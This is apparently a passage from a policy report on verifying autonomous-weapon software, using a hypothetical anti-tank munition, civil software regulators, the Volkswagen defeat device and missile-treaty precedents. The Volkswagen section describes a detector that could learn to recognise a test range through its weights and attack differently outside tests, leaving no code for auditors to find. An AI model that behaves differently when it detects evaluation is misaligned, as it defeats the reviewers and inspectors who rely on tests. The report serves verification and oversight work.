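The last result, from the vendor Attestable, is about twenty times faster per token than the one above it, even though the model is more than twice as large. Such proofs are not yet a standard product. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered them, and rated the method as needing more research.

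A server in a depot could produce proofs for the tank-hunter's detector. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) produced proofs for RetinaNet, an object detector with 34 million weights, on 800-by-800-pixel pictures, using a single server with 64 processor threads and 4 terabytes of memory. If a proof for the tank-hunter took as long as one for VGG16, the 299 pictures needed to detect a 1% difference would take about an hour and 43 minutes on one machine, and 30,000 pictures would take about a week.

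Producing a proof for every picture during flight is not feasible. The munition takes ten pictures a second, so one minute of flight would need more than three hours of proving on a large server. *Bionetta* (2025) reports that proofs for small models on users' own devices took from 3 seconds to nearly 4 minutes and used up to about 17 gigabytes of memory. The munition could instead commit to each picture in flight, and the host could later produce a proof for the one that led to an attack, if that picture survived.

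Some methods need less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes statistical proofs, which add only milliseconds. The host commits to the weights and to the network's internal values for each input. This works because models with sufficiently different outputs also have measurably different internal values. It should reveal whether a very different model has been substituted, but it might miss a retrained detector that differs only on excavators.

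Proof systems also round a network's numbers before generating a proof. Chen and colleagues used 10 bits for most models. The proof therefore applies to the rounded detector, so reviewers would have to test that version, just as they would a compressed one.

### The committed model and the munition

A proof of this kind shows that the committed model gave a certain result for a certain picture. The host could produce valid proofs on a server with the approved weights while the munitions in the depot hold different weights.

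The inspector needs other evidence that the commitment refers to the detector in the munition. A security chip that both sides trust could include the commitment in its signed report. Without one, the inspector could show a picture to the munition's camera, watch the arming circuit, and ask for a proof that the committed model makes the same decision. This would again check only a sample of the munition's behaviour, and a hidden computer could still give the right answers.

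The commitment, like the hash of the certified specification, must be made at the time of the review. Otherwise, the host could commit to a different model on the morning of the visit.

### Opening part of the weapon

Mittelsteadt's proposal for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is less mathematical. The host fully opens some parts of a weapon, called "verification zones", where inspectors may read the code and trace where instructions come from. The rest stays closed in "quarantine zones", which inspectors assume AI controls.

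Mittelsteadt gives the example of a drone that must not use force without a human decision. The system that releases its weapons is a verification zone, while its fuel management can stay closed. Inspectors can trace the instruction to fire back to a person if it comes from an open zone that contains no AI, but if it comes from a closed zone, they can't rule out that AI sent it.

A "checkpoint", a short program at the border of an open zone, controls which instructions may enter. It could let a closed navigation system send target coordinates but block any order to fire.

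In the tank-hunter, the instruction to attack comes from the detector, the part the host most wants to keep closed. Under Mittelsteadt's rule, the inspector would conclude that AI may control the attack, which everyone already knows. The zones become more useful if the inspector checks the limits instead. The host could let the inspector examine the arming circuit and the monitor that enforces the limits on area and time, and could add the threshold to the monitor's rules. The inspector could then read the whole monitor and confirm that every instruction to attack must pass through it.

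The threshold would be the hardest limit to verify, because the monitor receives its scores from the closed detector, and an altered detector could send a score of 0.95 for a lorry. The open zone gives much better evidence about the area and time limits, which don't depend on the detector's scores.

Mittelsteadt acknowledges that existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide this way. A checkpoint can slow a system down, and openness gives attackers more information to exploit. States would also have to keep secret technology out of the open zones, so the method suits future designs better than munitions already in depots. He compares the effort to chemical disarmament, which took the United States decades. He also considers scrambling code so that inspectors can run it without understanding it, but notes that DARPA estimated the best techniques would take only about a day to defeat.

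### Which munitions to check

Whatever the method, an inspector will rarely have time to check a whole stock. If the host has altered 5% of a large stock, the sampling formula from the picture tests gives the chance that *n* randomly chosen munitions include at least one altered one:

1 − 0.95^*n*

For *n* = 59 this is just over 95%. With 20 munitions it is still 64%, which might be enough to deter a host that fears exposure.

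In a small stock, the inspector has to check a larger share of the munitions. If two of forty are altered, which is also 5%, the inspector has to check 31 of the forty for the same confidence. The share also rises when alterations are rare. If only one munition among 1,000 were altered, the inspector would have to check 950.

These figures hold only if the check never misses an altered munition. If it catches half of them, the number for a large stock rises from 59 to 119.

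The host must not be able to predict or influence which munitions the draw selects. It should declare every munition by serial number and seal the depots before the draw takes place. To make the draw fair, the host can commit to a secret number, the inspector then announces another, and the host opens its commitment to reveal the first. The sum of the two numbers determines the selection, so neither side can steer it. The draw covers only declared munitions, so it would miss an undeclared stock completely.

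Random selection also limits what the host has to reveal, since most munitions stay closed. But one altered munition in a sample of 59 doesn't show whether the state ordered the change or a single crew made it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification for data centres with thousands of AI chips. Much of this doesn't transfer to a munition, which has no network traffic between thousands of chips to intercept and whose power use reveals little about which weights it runs. Their proposal to use monitoring devices that both sides have examined does carry over, and so do the three layers that rely on what people may know: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

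Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A state that secretly installed different detectors in thousands of tank-hunters would need engineers to train them, testers to try them and depot staff to load them, any of whom might talk. But when a crew lowers its own threshold to 0.70, only two or three people may be involved.

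## How do civil regulators check certified software after it is sold?

Regulators of slot machines, voting machines, cars and medical devices already check products whose makers can change the software without altering the casing. Some have done so since the 1980s, and their successes and failures suggest which checks would work on a weapon.

### Slot machines

Nevada approves a slot machine's control program, meaning any code that helps decide whether the player wins. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Regulation 14* (2026) excludes graphics and sound from this definition unless players need them to understand the game. A manufacturer must get written approval before changing the control program, but it can swap one pre-approved part for another. A similar rule for the tank-hunter would require approval for new weights but not for fixing a spelling mistake in a menu.

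A registered independent laboratory tests the machine and reports a hash of every relevant file as installed, so inspectors know which hashes to expect in the casino. The laboratory must also confirm that the source code it reviewed produces materially the same software as the version it tested. The Board can take apart up to two working models and can require a casino trial of up to 180 days.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier* lets casinos hash a program and look up whether the state has approved it. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes (2022), the Board may inspect every machine before it goes into play. The approval rules set no interval for later checks and do not indicate how often anyone finds an altered machine.

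The laboratories normally use SHA-1, a hash function with known flaws. In 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The regulation allows the Board's chair to approve another method.

### Voting machines

The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, certifies each version of a voting system. A testing laboratory hashes the certified files, and the EAC passes these trusted hashes to the states. In Texas, county officials compare them with hashes from their own machines when new equipment arrives and again before each election. The pre-election check covers a sample of ten machines of each type or 5% of them, whichever is fewer, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026), a course for election officials.

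A county with 60 ballot-marking machines therefore has to check three. If somebody had altered three of the 60, the sample would include an altered machine only about 14% of the time. If 5% of a large stock were altered, even a sample of ten would include an altered machine only about 40% of the time. Samples this small are better for detecting that a supplier has installed the wrong version on every machine.

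The check itself can also be faulty. In *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*, Mechler (2020), an examiner for Texas, describes forgetting to copy the trusted hashes onto the USB drive while following the procedure from the vendor, ES&S. The checking program still reported a match.

The ES&S program used diff, a standard tool that lists the differences between two files. When one file was missing, diff listed no differences and sent its error message to a separate output that the program didn't read, so the program treated the empty list as a match. Checking the number that diff returns, which is 0 if the files are the same, 1 if they differ and 2 if something went wrong, would have prevented the mistake. Mechler found the same bug in the checks for six other types of ES&S machine. Before relying on a file reader for the tank-hunter, inspectors should test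 it with an altered file, and then with no reference file, to confirm that it reports a failure both times.

For the computers that manage elections, the ES&S procedure created its reference hashes immediately after installation. Later checks could therefore detect changes made since then, but could not confirm that the installed software was certified. Mechler also learned that ES&S staff had sometimes done the checks for customers. The company denied this to the journalist Kim Zetter, saying that counties had always done the hash checks themselves.

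Zetter (2021) reports in *Voting's Hash Problem* that some ES&S machines had also failed the check, and that the company told counties to ignore these failures, saying the only difference was a small image file showing a copyright date. The legal director at the Texas Secretary of State's office objected that a county could not tell an expected mismatch from a malicious one. The testing laboratories agreed with ES&S that the file was harmless, and officials let counties use the software in the presidential election a few weeks later. A commander whose munition failed such a check the day before a battle would be under even more pressure to accept this kind of explanation.

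Certification had not caught the faulty checker. In 2008, GAO had recommended that the EAC set up a way to test vendors' checking tools, but Zetter reports that four years later the commission had no plans to do so.

A newer voting system from the vendor Hart has a built-in checking tool. Appel (2025), in *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System*, considers the tool adequate for finding a wrong version installed by mistake, but warns that an attacker could alter it to report false hashes. Officials can get better evidence by removing the memory card and hashing its files on another computer. They can also check the operating system this way, but each machine encrypts its copy with its own key, so the expected hash differs between machines. No available method checks the BIOS, the low-level program that starts the computer.

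Appel recommends checking a random selection of voting machines. As the ultimate safeguard, he wants people to count a random sample of paper ballots by hand, because that would expose a wrong result whatever software the machines were running. Comparable evidence for the tank-hunter would be a record of what it attacked, made by something other than its own computer.

### Road vehicles

Car regulators have concentrated on the software updates that carmakers send to vehicles already on the road. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets rules for these updates. According to Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, the aim is that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with its type approval, the official permission to sell a model.

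The carmaker assigns an identification number, called an RXSWIN, to the software relevant to a particular regulation, such as the one on steering. An inspector can read the number from the vehicle and determine the software's approval status, as the testing company UL explains in *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156*. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions the number covers, and must assess whether each update, including those installed in a workshop, affects the existing approval or requires an extension. Makers must also supply evidence for market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections (Haldex, *What is R156?*).

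An RXSWIN is a label, so it doesn't change automatically when the software does. If somebody altered the steering software without changing the number, an inspector who read only the number would miss the change. The records associated with the number are more valuable, because they link each vehicle to a list of versions and to a decision about each update. For the tank-hunter, they would show who had decided that the snow-trained detector needed no new review.

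Governments hesitate to rely on each other's checks even for cars. Carmakers need a certificate for the system they use to manage software updates. Several delegations to a UN working party opposed automatically recognising certificates issued by other countries, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. Allies that share a weapon would probably be at least as reluctant to accept each other's legal reviews.

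### Volkswagen's diesel engines

Regulation 156 depends heavily on the manufacturer's own assessment of its updates. Before the regulation existed, Volkswagen sold cars with forbidden software for years and later used an update to make the cheating more effective.

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty, it admitted in a statement of facts agreed with the Justice Department that it had cheated emissions tests. In 2006 its engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to apply. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough customers would want. Regulators tested cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds, so the engineers wrote software that recognised the pattern. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but switched to another mode on the road, where the car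 sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Software that detects an emissions test and runs a car's full pollution controls only during the test is known as a defeat device. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, listed some of the inputs Volkswagen's software used, including speed, steering-wheel position, how long the engine had been running and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. Some Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

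In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' Volkswagens. The company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was turning, since nobody steers during a test on rollers. Volkswagen put the new function into new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance, while telling regulators and customers that the 2014 update was an improvement.

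Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the emissions of three European diesels on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. The two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official test. After the results came out in 2014, California's regulator, CARB, worked with the EPA to run more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. Volkswagen offered fixes and false explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

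About 590,000 vehicles sold in the United States had defeat devices, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Those with a larger engine emitted up to nine times the limit. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements.

Every affected Volkswagen had a valid certificate and could pass the official test. Comparing hashes would not have exposed the original software, because the cheating code was already there when the cars were certified, like a backdoor added before a review. The 2014 update would have changed the hash, but Volkswagen had an innocent explanation ready.

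A dishonest manufacturer could make a tank-hunting munition recognise a test in many ways. The munition has its coordinates, so its software could follow the reviewed targeting criteria whenever it is over the official test range. The software could also detect that a recorder had replaced the warhead, or that images were arriving through a test connector. Volkswagen's engineers wrote ordinary code, which an auditor with the source could in principle have found, but a target detector could learn to recognise a test range through its weights, leaving no line of code for an auditor to find. Testers can make recognition harder by changing the place and time without notice and by keeping the munition as close as possible to its combat state. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its own testing.

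### Approving changes in advance

Under current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes to a medical device's learned model along with the device. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new application each time, though other changes may still need one, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

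According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact. The manufacturer validates the changes, so the quality of each update depends largely on how strict the plan is and whether the manufacturer follows it.

A legal review could approve a range of changes in the same way. For the tank-hunter, the plan might sort them like this:

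| Change | Covered by the plan? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on snow-covered ground | Yes | Passes the original tests and new ones in snow |
| Retraining on tanks covered in tyres | Yes | Also passes tests on silage heaps and other objects with tyres |
| Compressing the model | Yes | Passes the tests on the munition's own chip |
| Fitting a new camera | No | Needs a new review |
| Adding self-propelled guns as targets | No | Needs a new review |
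| Lowering the threshold below 0.90 | No | Needs a new review |

Such a plan would also reduce the legal dispute over which modifications make a weapon new, because lawyers and engineers would have decided this before anyone needed the update. The plan could set the tests that any retrained detector must pass, though it could not cover every disguise an enemy might invent.

Frequent updates make it more likely that a substandard detector will pass the test. Even with 30,000 test pictures, a detector only just over the tank-hunter's error limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If engineers tried 20 such detectors, each on fresh pictures, the chance that at least one would pass is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). If they reused the same pictures, they could gradually tune the detector to them. The plan should limit the number of attempts and give the pictures to a test team that doesn't answer to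 the developers. It should also require every new build to be compared with the one the lawyers reviewed, since small losses of accuracy could add up over 20 updates.

### Regulators have powers that inspectors lack

A manufacturer that refuses to cooperate with a civil regulator can lose its market. The EPA could refuse Volkswagen the certificates it needed to sell cars. The company was put on probation for three years under an independent monitor, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Nevada can revoke a gambling machine's approval, and its Gaming Control Board is entitled to immediate access to the laboratories that test the machines.

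Outsiders can also test these products. The West Virginia researchers could measure the exhaust without Volkswagen's source code or permission, using the same models the company sold to the public.

A state that owns tank-hunters can give its auditors most of these powers, including the power to take munitions from depots without notice, dismantle them, and stop payments to a contractor that supplied the wrong build. If the contract allows it, a buyer can test and dismantle some of the munitions it has bought, though the seller might keep a different version for its own forces.

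An inspector from a rival state can't buy an autonomous anti-tank weapon from a dealer, fine the host state or order its engineers to hand over emails. The host owns every munition and can refuse to let the inspector choose samples at random. If the inspector finds a mismatch, the host can claim that the file responsible is a harmless image and end the visit.

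## What has arms control learned from capabilities that software can change?

Treaties have sometimes given inspectors from a rival state access they would otherwise lack. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, inspected each other's missiles and bombers for more than thirty years. In several cases the property that mattered was hidden inside a casing or easy to change, and the two sides seldom examined it directly. They usually measured a physical feature associated with it or restricted every object that might have it.

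### One warhead or three

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The two had the same first stage, and the Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases. American negotiators feared that a sealed canister declared as an SS-25 might hold an SS-20, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

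The SS-20 missile carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure the neutrons coming through the canister wall. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. At later inspections, a missile passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. If the difference was larger, the Soviets had to open the canister. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings.

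Such a wide tolerance worked because three warheads emit far more neutrons than one. But the neutrons indicated the number of warheads, not the type of missile, so an SS-20 with two warheads removed might have passed. The random opening guarded against that.

Under the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, a 1989 agreement between the two governments, inspectors at the former SS-20 launcher factory could simply count axles, because the SS-20's launcher had six. The agreement also let the host keep out any inspection device that it believed could do something unrelated to the inspection. A host would find it hard to object to a neutron counter on those grounds, but could easily object to a file reader for the tank-hunter, because a computer that can hash a detector can also copy it.

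Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors used the neutron equipment again under two later treaties, START and New START, to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. No instrument could check the tank-hunter's threshold this way, because a munition set to 0.70 looks, weighs and radiates the same as one set to 0.90.

### Missile tests and bombers

During a test flight, a missile radios back measurements, called telemetry, such as its acceleration and the moment each stage separates. Foreign analysts who can intercept and read this telemetry can estimate how much weight the missile lifts and how many warheads it releases. SALT II, a 1979 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that never entered into force, prohibited encrypting telemetry where this impeded verification. The two governments then argued over which encryption impeded it.

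START, signed in 1991, had a clearer rule. Article X required a state to broadcast all the telemetry from each test of a long-range missile without encrypting or jamming it, with limited exceptions, and then to hand over the recordings and the data needed to interpret them. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year.

Telemetry is the closest these treaties came to exchanging data about how a machine behaves. Each side chose what to measure, but the figures had to match a flight that the other side could track by radar. The tank-hunter's owner could hand over every score from a trial, but radar could not confirm those scores. The owner could also fly the trial with the reviewed detector and then load a different one.

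SALT II used a counting rule for missiles that looked alike. If a state had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile, regardless of how many warheads it carried. An equivalent rule for autonomous weapons would treat every tank-hunting munition as able to attack anything that any version of it had attacked in a test. Inspectors would then not need to check the software, but the rule would not help a state show that its munitions attack only the narrower range of targets that was approved.

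Bombers raised a similar problem because one aircraft can carry many kinds of weapon. SALT II relied partly on "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can do a particular job. For example, an aircraft without bomb-bay doors can't drop bombs from inside its body. For some existing bombers, a visible mark was enough. The United States added a curved fairing at the wing roots of the B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles. The fairing played no part in launching the missiles but was meant to let Soviet satellites identify the aircraft.

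Under New START, the US Air Force converted its B-1B bombers to carry only conventional weapons. Technicians welded metal sleeves into the mounting points for external missile pylons and removed the cable connectors for nuclear weapons from the bomb bays, and Russian inspectors could view the changes. But Russia complained that it could not confirm that some converted B-52H bombers and submarine launch tubes were no longer capable of nuclear use. Part of the dispute was about how easily the United States could reverse the changes.

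### The launchers in Romania and Poland

In their dispute over Aegis Ashore, Russia and the United States agreed about much of the visible hardware but not about whether the software and electronics behind it mattered. Aegis Ashore is an American missile defence system that uses warship equipment on land. Its site in Romania became operational in May 2016, and the United States planned another in Poland. Each site was to hold 24 interceptors in Mk 41 launchers, which are blocks of vertical tubes.

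On ships, the Mk 41 also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles. The US Navy describes it as a "multi-missile, multi-mission launcher", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia said that putting the launcher on land flagrantly violated the INF Treaty, because it could then launch intermediate-range cruise missiles from the ground.

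The treaty's wording favoured the United States. It defined a banned launcher by the missile it launches and a ground-launched missile partly by how it is launched, which the Congressional Research Service calls somewhat circular. Under Article VII, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Sunday’s US Missile Launch, Explained*, a launcher broke the treaty only once it had fired a prohibited missile from the ground. No Mk 41 had done so. This answered the legal complaint but not the underlying worry about what the launchers could do in a crisis.

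The State Department said in December 2017 that the Aegis Ashore sites lacked "the software, fire control hardware, support equipment, and other infrastructure" needed to launch Tomahawks. Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, had conceded that the system "may look a lot like the system on a cruiser", according to the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty*. An inspector could have looked for some of the missing items, such as a cabinet of fire control electronics. It is much harder to confirm that software is missing, and somebody could install it after the visit.

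Earlier treaties required similar systems with different purposes to have visible functional differences, but the INF Treaty did not. The Congressional Research Service suggested that the United States might benefit politically from taking extra steps to convince Russia. Without them, Russia had only an American promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Not all American experts thought the difference would last. Defense.info's *Aegis Ashore* (2019) quotes Abraham Denmark, a former Pentagon official, as saying in 2018 that the two Aegis Ashore sites "could fairly readily be turned" to offensive use.

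The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. On 18 August the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 launcher on San Nicolas Island, California. The launcher appeared to be bolted to a lorry trailer. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* describes it as the same type of launcher used at the US missile-defence site in Romania, "though in a different configuration".

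President Putin said that the violation was now evident and that firing such missiles from Romania or Poland "only requires software tweaks" (PBS, *Putin says U.S. missile test warrants a response*). A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the tested system was not Aegis Ashore, and that Aegis Ashore could not fire a Tomahawk (Willett, *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF*).

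The test proved that a Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk beyond 500 kilometres. It also showed that the United States could assemble such a system from existing parts with little difficulty, although the work probably took longer than sixteen days, since officials had announced the plan in March. It did not show that the launchers in Romania could fire Tomahawks that summer, or that new software alone would have converted them. The launch could not violate the treaty, which had already ended.

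Similarly, an inspector who got an unapproved detector to run in one tank-hunting munition on a workbench would learn that the hardware accepts other software, but not which detector the munitions in the depot contain.

In January 2022, with Russian troops massed around Ukraine, the United States offered to discuss a "transparency mechanism" to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. The offer was in a confidential paper that the Spanish newspaper El País published. In return, Russia would have to offer similar transparency at two missile bases chosen by the United States. The United States would first have to consult its NATO allies, particularly Romania and Poland, according to WISH-TV's *Leaked text suggests possible US-Russia missile arrangement*. In *The U.S. and NATO Deliver Written Responses to Russia's Security Demands*, the Polish research institute PISM expected the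 mechanism to consist of inspections.

The offer covered missiles, not software. A Tomahawk is more than five metres long, so an inspector could confirm that none of the tubes held one. The United States could still have brought Tomahawks in later, but moving missiles takes longer than installing a program and is easier for satellites to spot. Russia invaded Ukraine four weeks after the offer, and the two governments never set up the mechanism.

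It might not have ended the quarrel anyway. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested in 2019 that no amount of transparency would satisfy Putin, because he seemed to object mainly to missile defences in Europe in general.

### What could stand in for the targeting criteria?

The INF Treaty banned conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, even though the nuclear ones were the main concern. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) points out that a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to verify. It suggests treating weapons that use AI the same way, by restricting physical features that are easy to observe and hard to change. The table applies the idea to the tank-hunter.

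| Feature | What an inspector could learn from it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | The longest possible flight | What the munition attacks during that flight |
| Sensor | Which kinds of object it can detect at all | How the detector sorts the objects it sees |
| Chip | Roughly how large a network it can run | Which network it runs |
| Warhead | What it can destroy, and how far fragments fly | Whether it hits a tank or an excavator |
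| Data link | Whether an operator could cancel an attack | Whether any operator does |

The battery is a fairly good substitute for the limits on time and area. If the munition flies at 100 km/h and its battery lasts 30 minutes, it can't attack anything more than 50 kilometres from the launcher, whatever area the crew has loaded. This limit is much coarser than a permitted area five kilometres wide, but nobody can change it by editing a file.

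A sensor can narrow the class of targets if lawful targets have a physical property that civilian objects lack. Editing the Harpy's signal library could not make it attack a lorry that emits no radar signal, but it could make it attack a civilian radar. A camera does not limit targets in this way, because it can detect buses as well as tanks.

Controlling chips is a poor substitute for checking software. Lamberth and Scharre explain that controls on computing power work best when a developer is training a large model, because running a finished model takes far less computing power. Even the cheap guidance modules made in Ukraine can recognise targets.

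A small armour-piercing warhead would protect bystanders better than one that scatters fragments, but it would still kill the driver if it hit an excavator. An inspector cannot tell from a data link whether a person will control the attack. Altmann, a physicist who works on disarmament, notes that the same weapon can attack under remote control or on its own, depending only on its control software. But if the munition has no data link, the inspector at least knows that nobody can choose or cancel its target after launch.

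These features constrain how far the tank-hunter flies and how much damage it does much better than they constrain what it treats as a tank. To constrain the detector more directly, engineers could turn part of the software into hardware. Lamberth and Scharre mention read-only memory and purpose-built chips as ways to lock code that nobody should alter. The manufacturer could store the reviewed weights and threshold on a chip that cannot be rewritten, and inspectors could seal its housing. Changing the detector would then require opening the munition and replacing the chip, which would break the seal.

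Updates would be slower, because technicians would have to fit a new chip in every munition. The owner could no longer send a detector retrained on tyre-covered tanks to the front overnight, so an army that expects its enemy to change disguises every week would probably refuse the arrangement. The permitted area could not go on the chip, since it changes with each sortie.

States could instead ban the whole class of weapons that might include the one they fear. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Altmann agrees that a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to verify, because bomb bays and weapon mounts are visible. But he thinks it is too late for such a ban, because about 40 countries own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

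A rule about physical form can also miss the harm it was meant to prevent. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it was delivered by projectiles. Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915, which the wording technically allowed.

### Would states accept inspectors?

In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) considers a ban on autonomous weapons that would leave remotely controlled ones legal. He argues that armed forces would find foreign inspection of a weapon's control program much too intrusive, and that even if the weapon passed, somebody could quickly upload a version that attacks autonomously. He concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that a weapon can't attack autonomously, and proposes checking records after attacks instead.

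His objection that inspections are intrusive is weaker than his objection that software can be changed afterwards. Information barriers and proofs about secret models might make an inspection less intrusive, if states trusted them. But a later upload would defeat even a perfect inspection that the host had welcomed. This problem is even greater for the tank-hunter, because its owner has legitimate reasons to upload new software every week.

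Short-notice inspections worked for missiles but would help less with software. Under the INF Treaty, the hosts had up to nine hours to bring an inspection team to the site, and it is hard to hide evidence of a violation at a missile base in that time. If reloading a munition's software takes five minutes, one technician could restore the legally reviewed version on forty tank-hunting munitions in three hours and twenty minutes.

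Lamberth and Scharre accept the upload problem but are less pessimistic about solving it. Besides fixing code in hardware, they consider devices on each weapon that would alert inspectors whenever the software changed. They warn that such alerts could be dangerous, because if a state improved its software on the eve of a conflict, its rivals might take the alert as a sign of cheating. If updates were weekly, alerts would also be too frequent to mean much, unless inspectors could check each new version against an approved list. Lamberth and Scharre consider intrusive inspections a weak option until someone solves the problem of quick software changes after a visit.

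Political conditions have also worsened. New START expired in February 2026, as Help Net Security notes. It was the last treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

### Do states need inspectors?

Many arms agreements have no inspectors. Lamberth and Scharre argue that a limit's success depends on how much states want it and how workable it is. States want a limit more when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. A limit is more workable when the rule is clear, armed forces can reliably obey it, others can tell whether they are obeying it, and few countries have to agree.

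A rule that each state's weapons may attack only what its own reviewers approved would do badly by these standards. Anti-tank drones are valuable, and many countries can make them. The approved criteria differ between states and are usually secret, so a rival wouldn't know what the rule allowed. A crew could break the rule by changing one number, perhaps by mistake. Accidental violations can end restraint. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the London Blitz followed.

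Fear of retaliation also keeps states to their agreements. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. The threat of retaliation deters violations only if each side can recognise them. When a tank-hunting weapon destroys a civilian lorry, the enemy can't tell whether someone lowered the weapon's threshold for attack or its detector made a mistake. The enemy might retaliate for an accident, or excuse a deliberate change as an accident.

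Armies have largely kept to the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, though neither has an inspection system. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, say that the laser ban has worked remarkably well so far. They argue that states need enough transparency to see whether others comply, which national intelligence can sometimes provide. Restraint doesn't depend on the technology being scarce, since police forces widely use expanding bullets.

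The laser protocol prohibits lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on their power, so it depends on a design purpose that inspectors could hardly measure. But this ban and the one on expanding bullets are simple, and neither deprives armies of a weapon they badly want. Violations also leave traces, because a surgeon can recognise an expanded bullet and an army would notice if many of its soldiers lost their sight.

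A simple rule for autonomous weapons might work in the same way. If states agreed that such weapons must never target people, the other side could see repeated attacks on soldiers in open fields, although it would still have to establish that no operator had chosen the targets. But a rival would need access to the tank-hunter munitions to find out whether they still used the 0.90 threshold, and so far no treaty has given inspectors that kind of access to a weapon's software.

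## Can compliance be established after an attack?

Because somebody can upload new software minutes after an inspection, some arms controllers prefer to check attacks afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) set out an early version of this idea in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots. They believed, as Altmann repeated in 2024, that nobody can confirm in advance that a weapon can't attack autonomously. They therefore proposed a treaty requiring a person to select every target, and a way for states to show later that a person did.

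### The glass box

Their scheme is for remotely operated weapons, and it works as follows:

1. An operator selects a target at a console and orders the attack. The console saves the data from just before the order, which could include the pictures on the screen, a video of the operator's hands, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record. A tamper-proof device on the console stores only the record's hash and the time of the order.
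3. The console sends the hash and time to a similar device on the weapon, which notes when the weapon fires. If the order caused the shot, it must have the earlier time.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that both devices work, and copy the hashes into a repository.
5. If there is good reason to suspect that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks for the record. The state opens the relevant parts, and the inspectors check them against the hash.

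Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public. Somebody who broke into the repository would find only hashes, so the state reveals almost nothing until an attack is in dispute. The scheme also gives the state a way to refute false accusations. Gubrud and Altmann present it as a first sketch and concede that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult.

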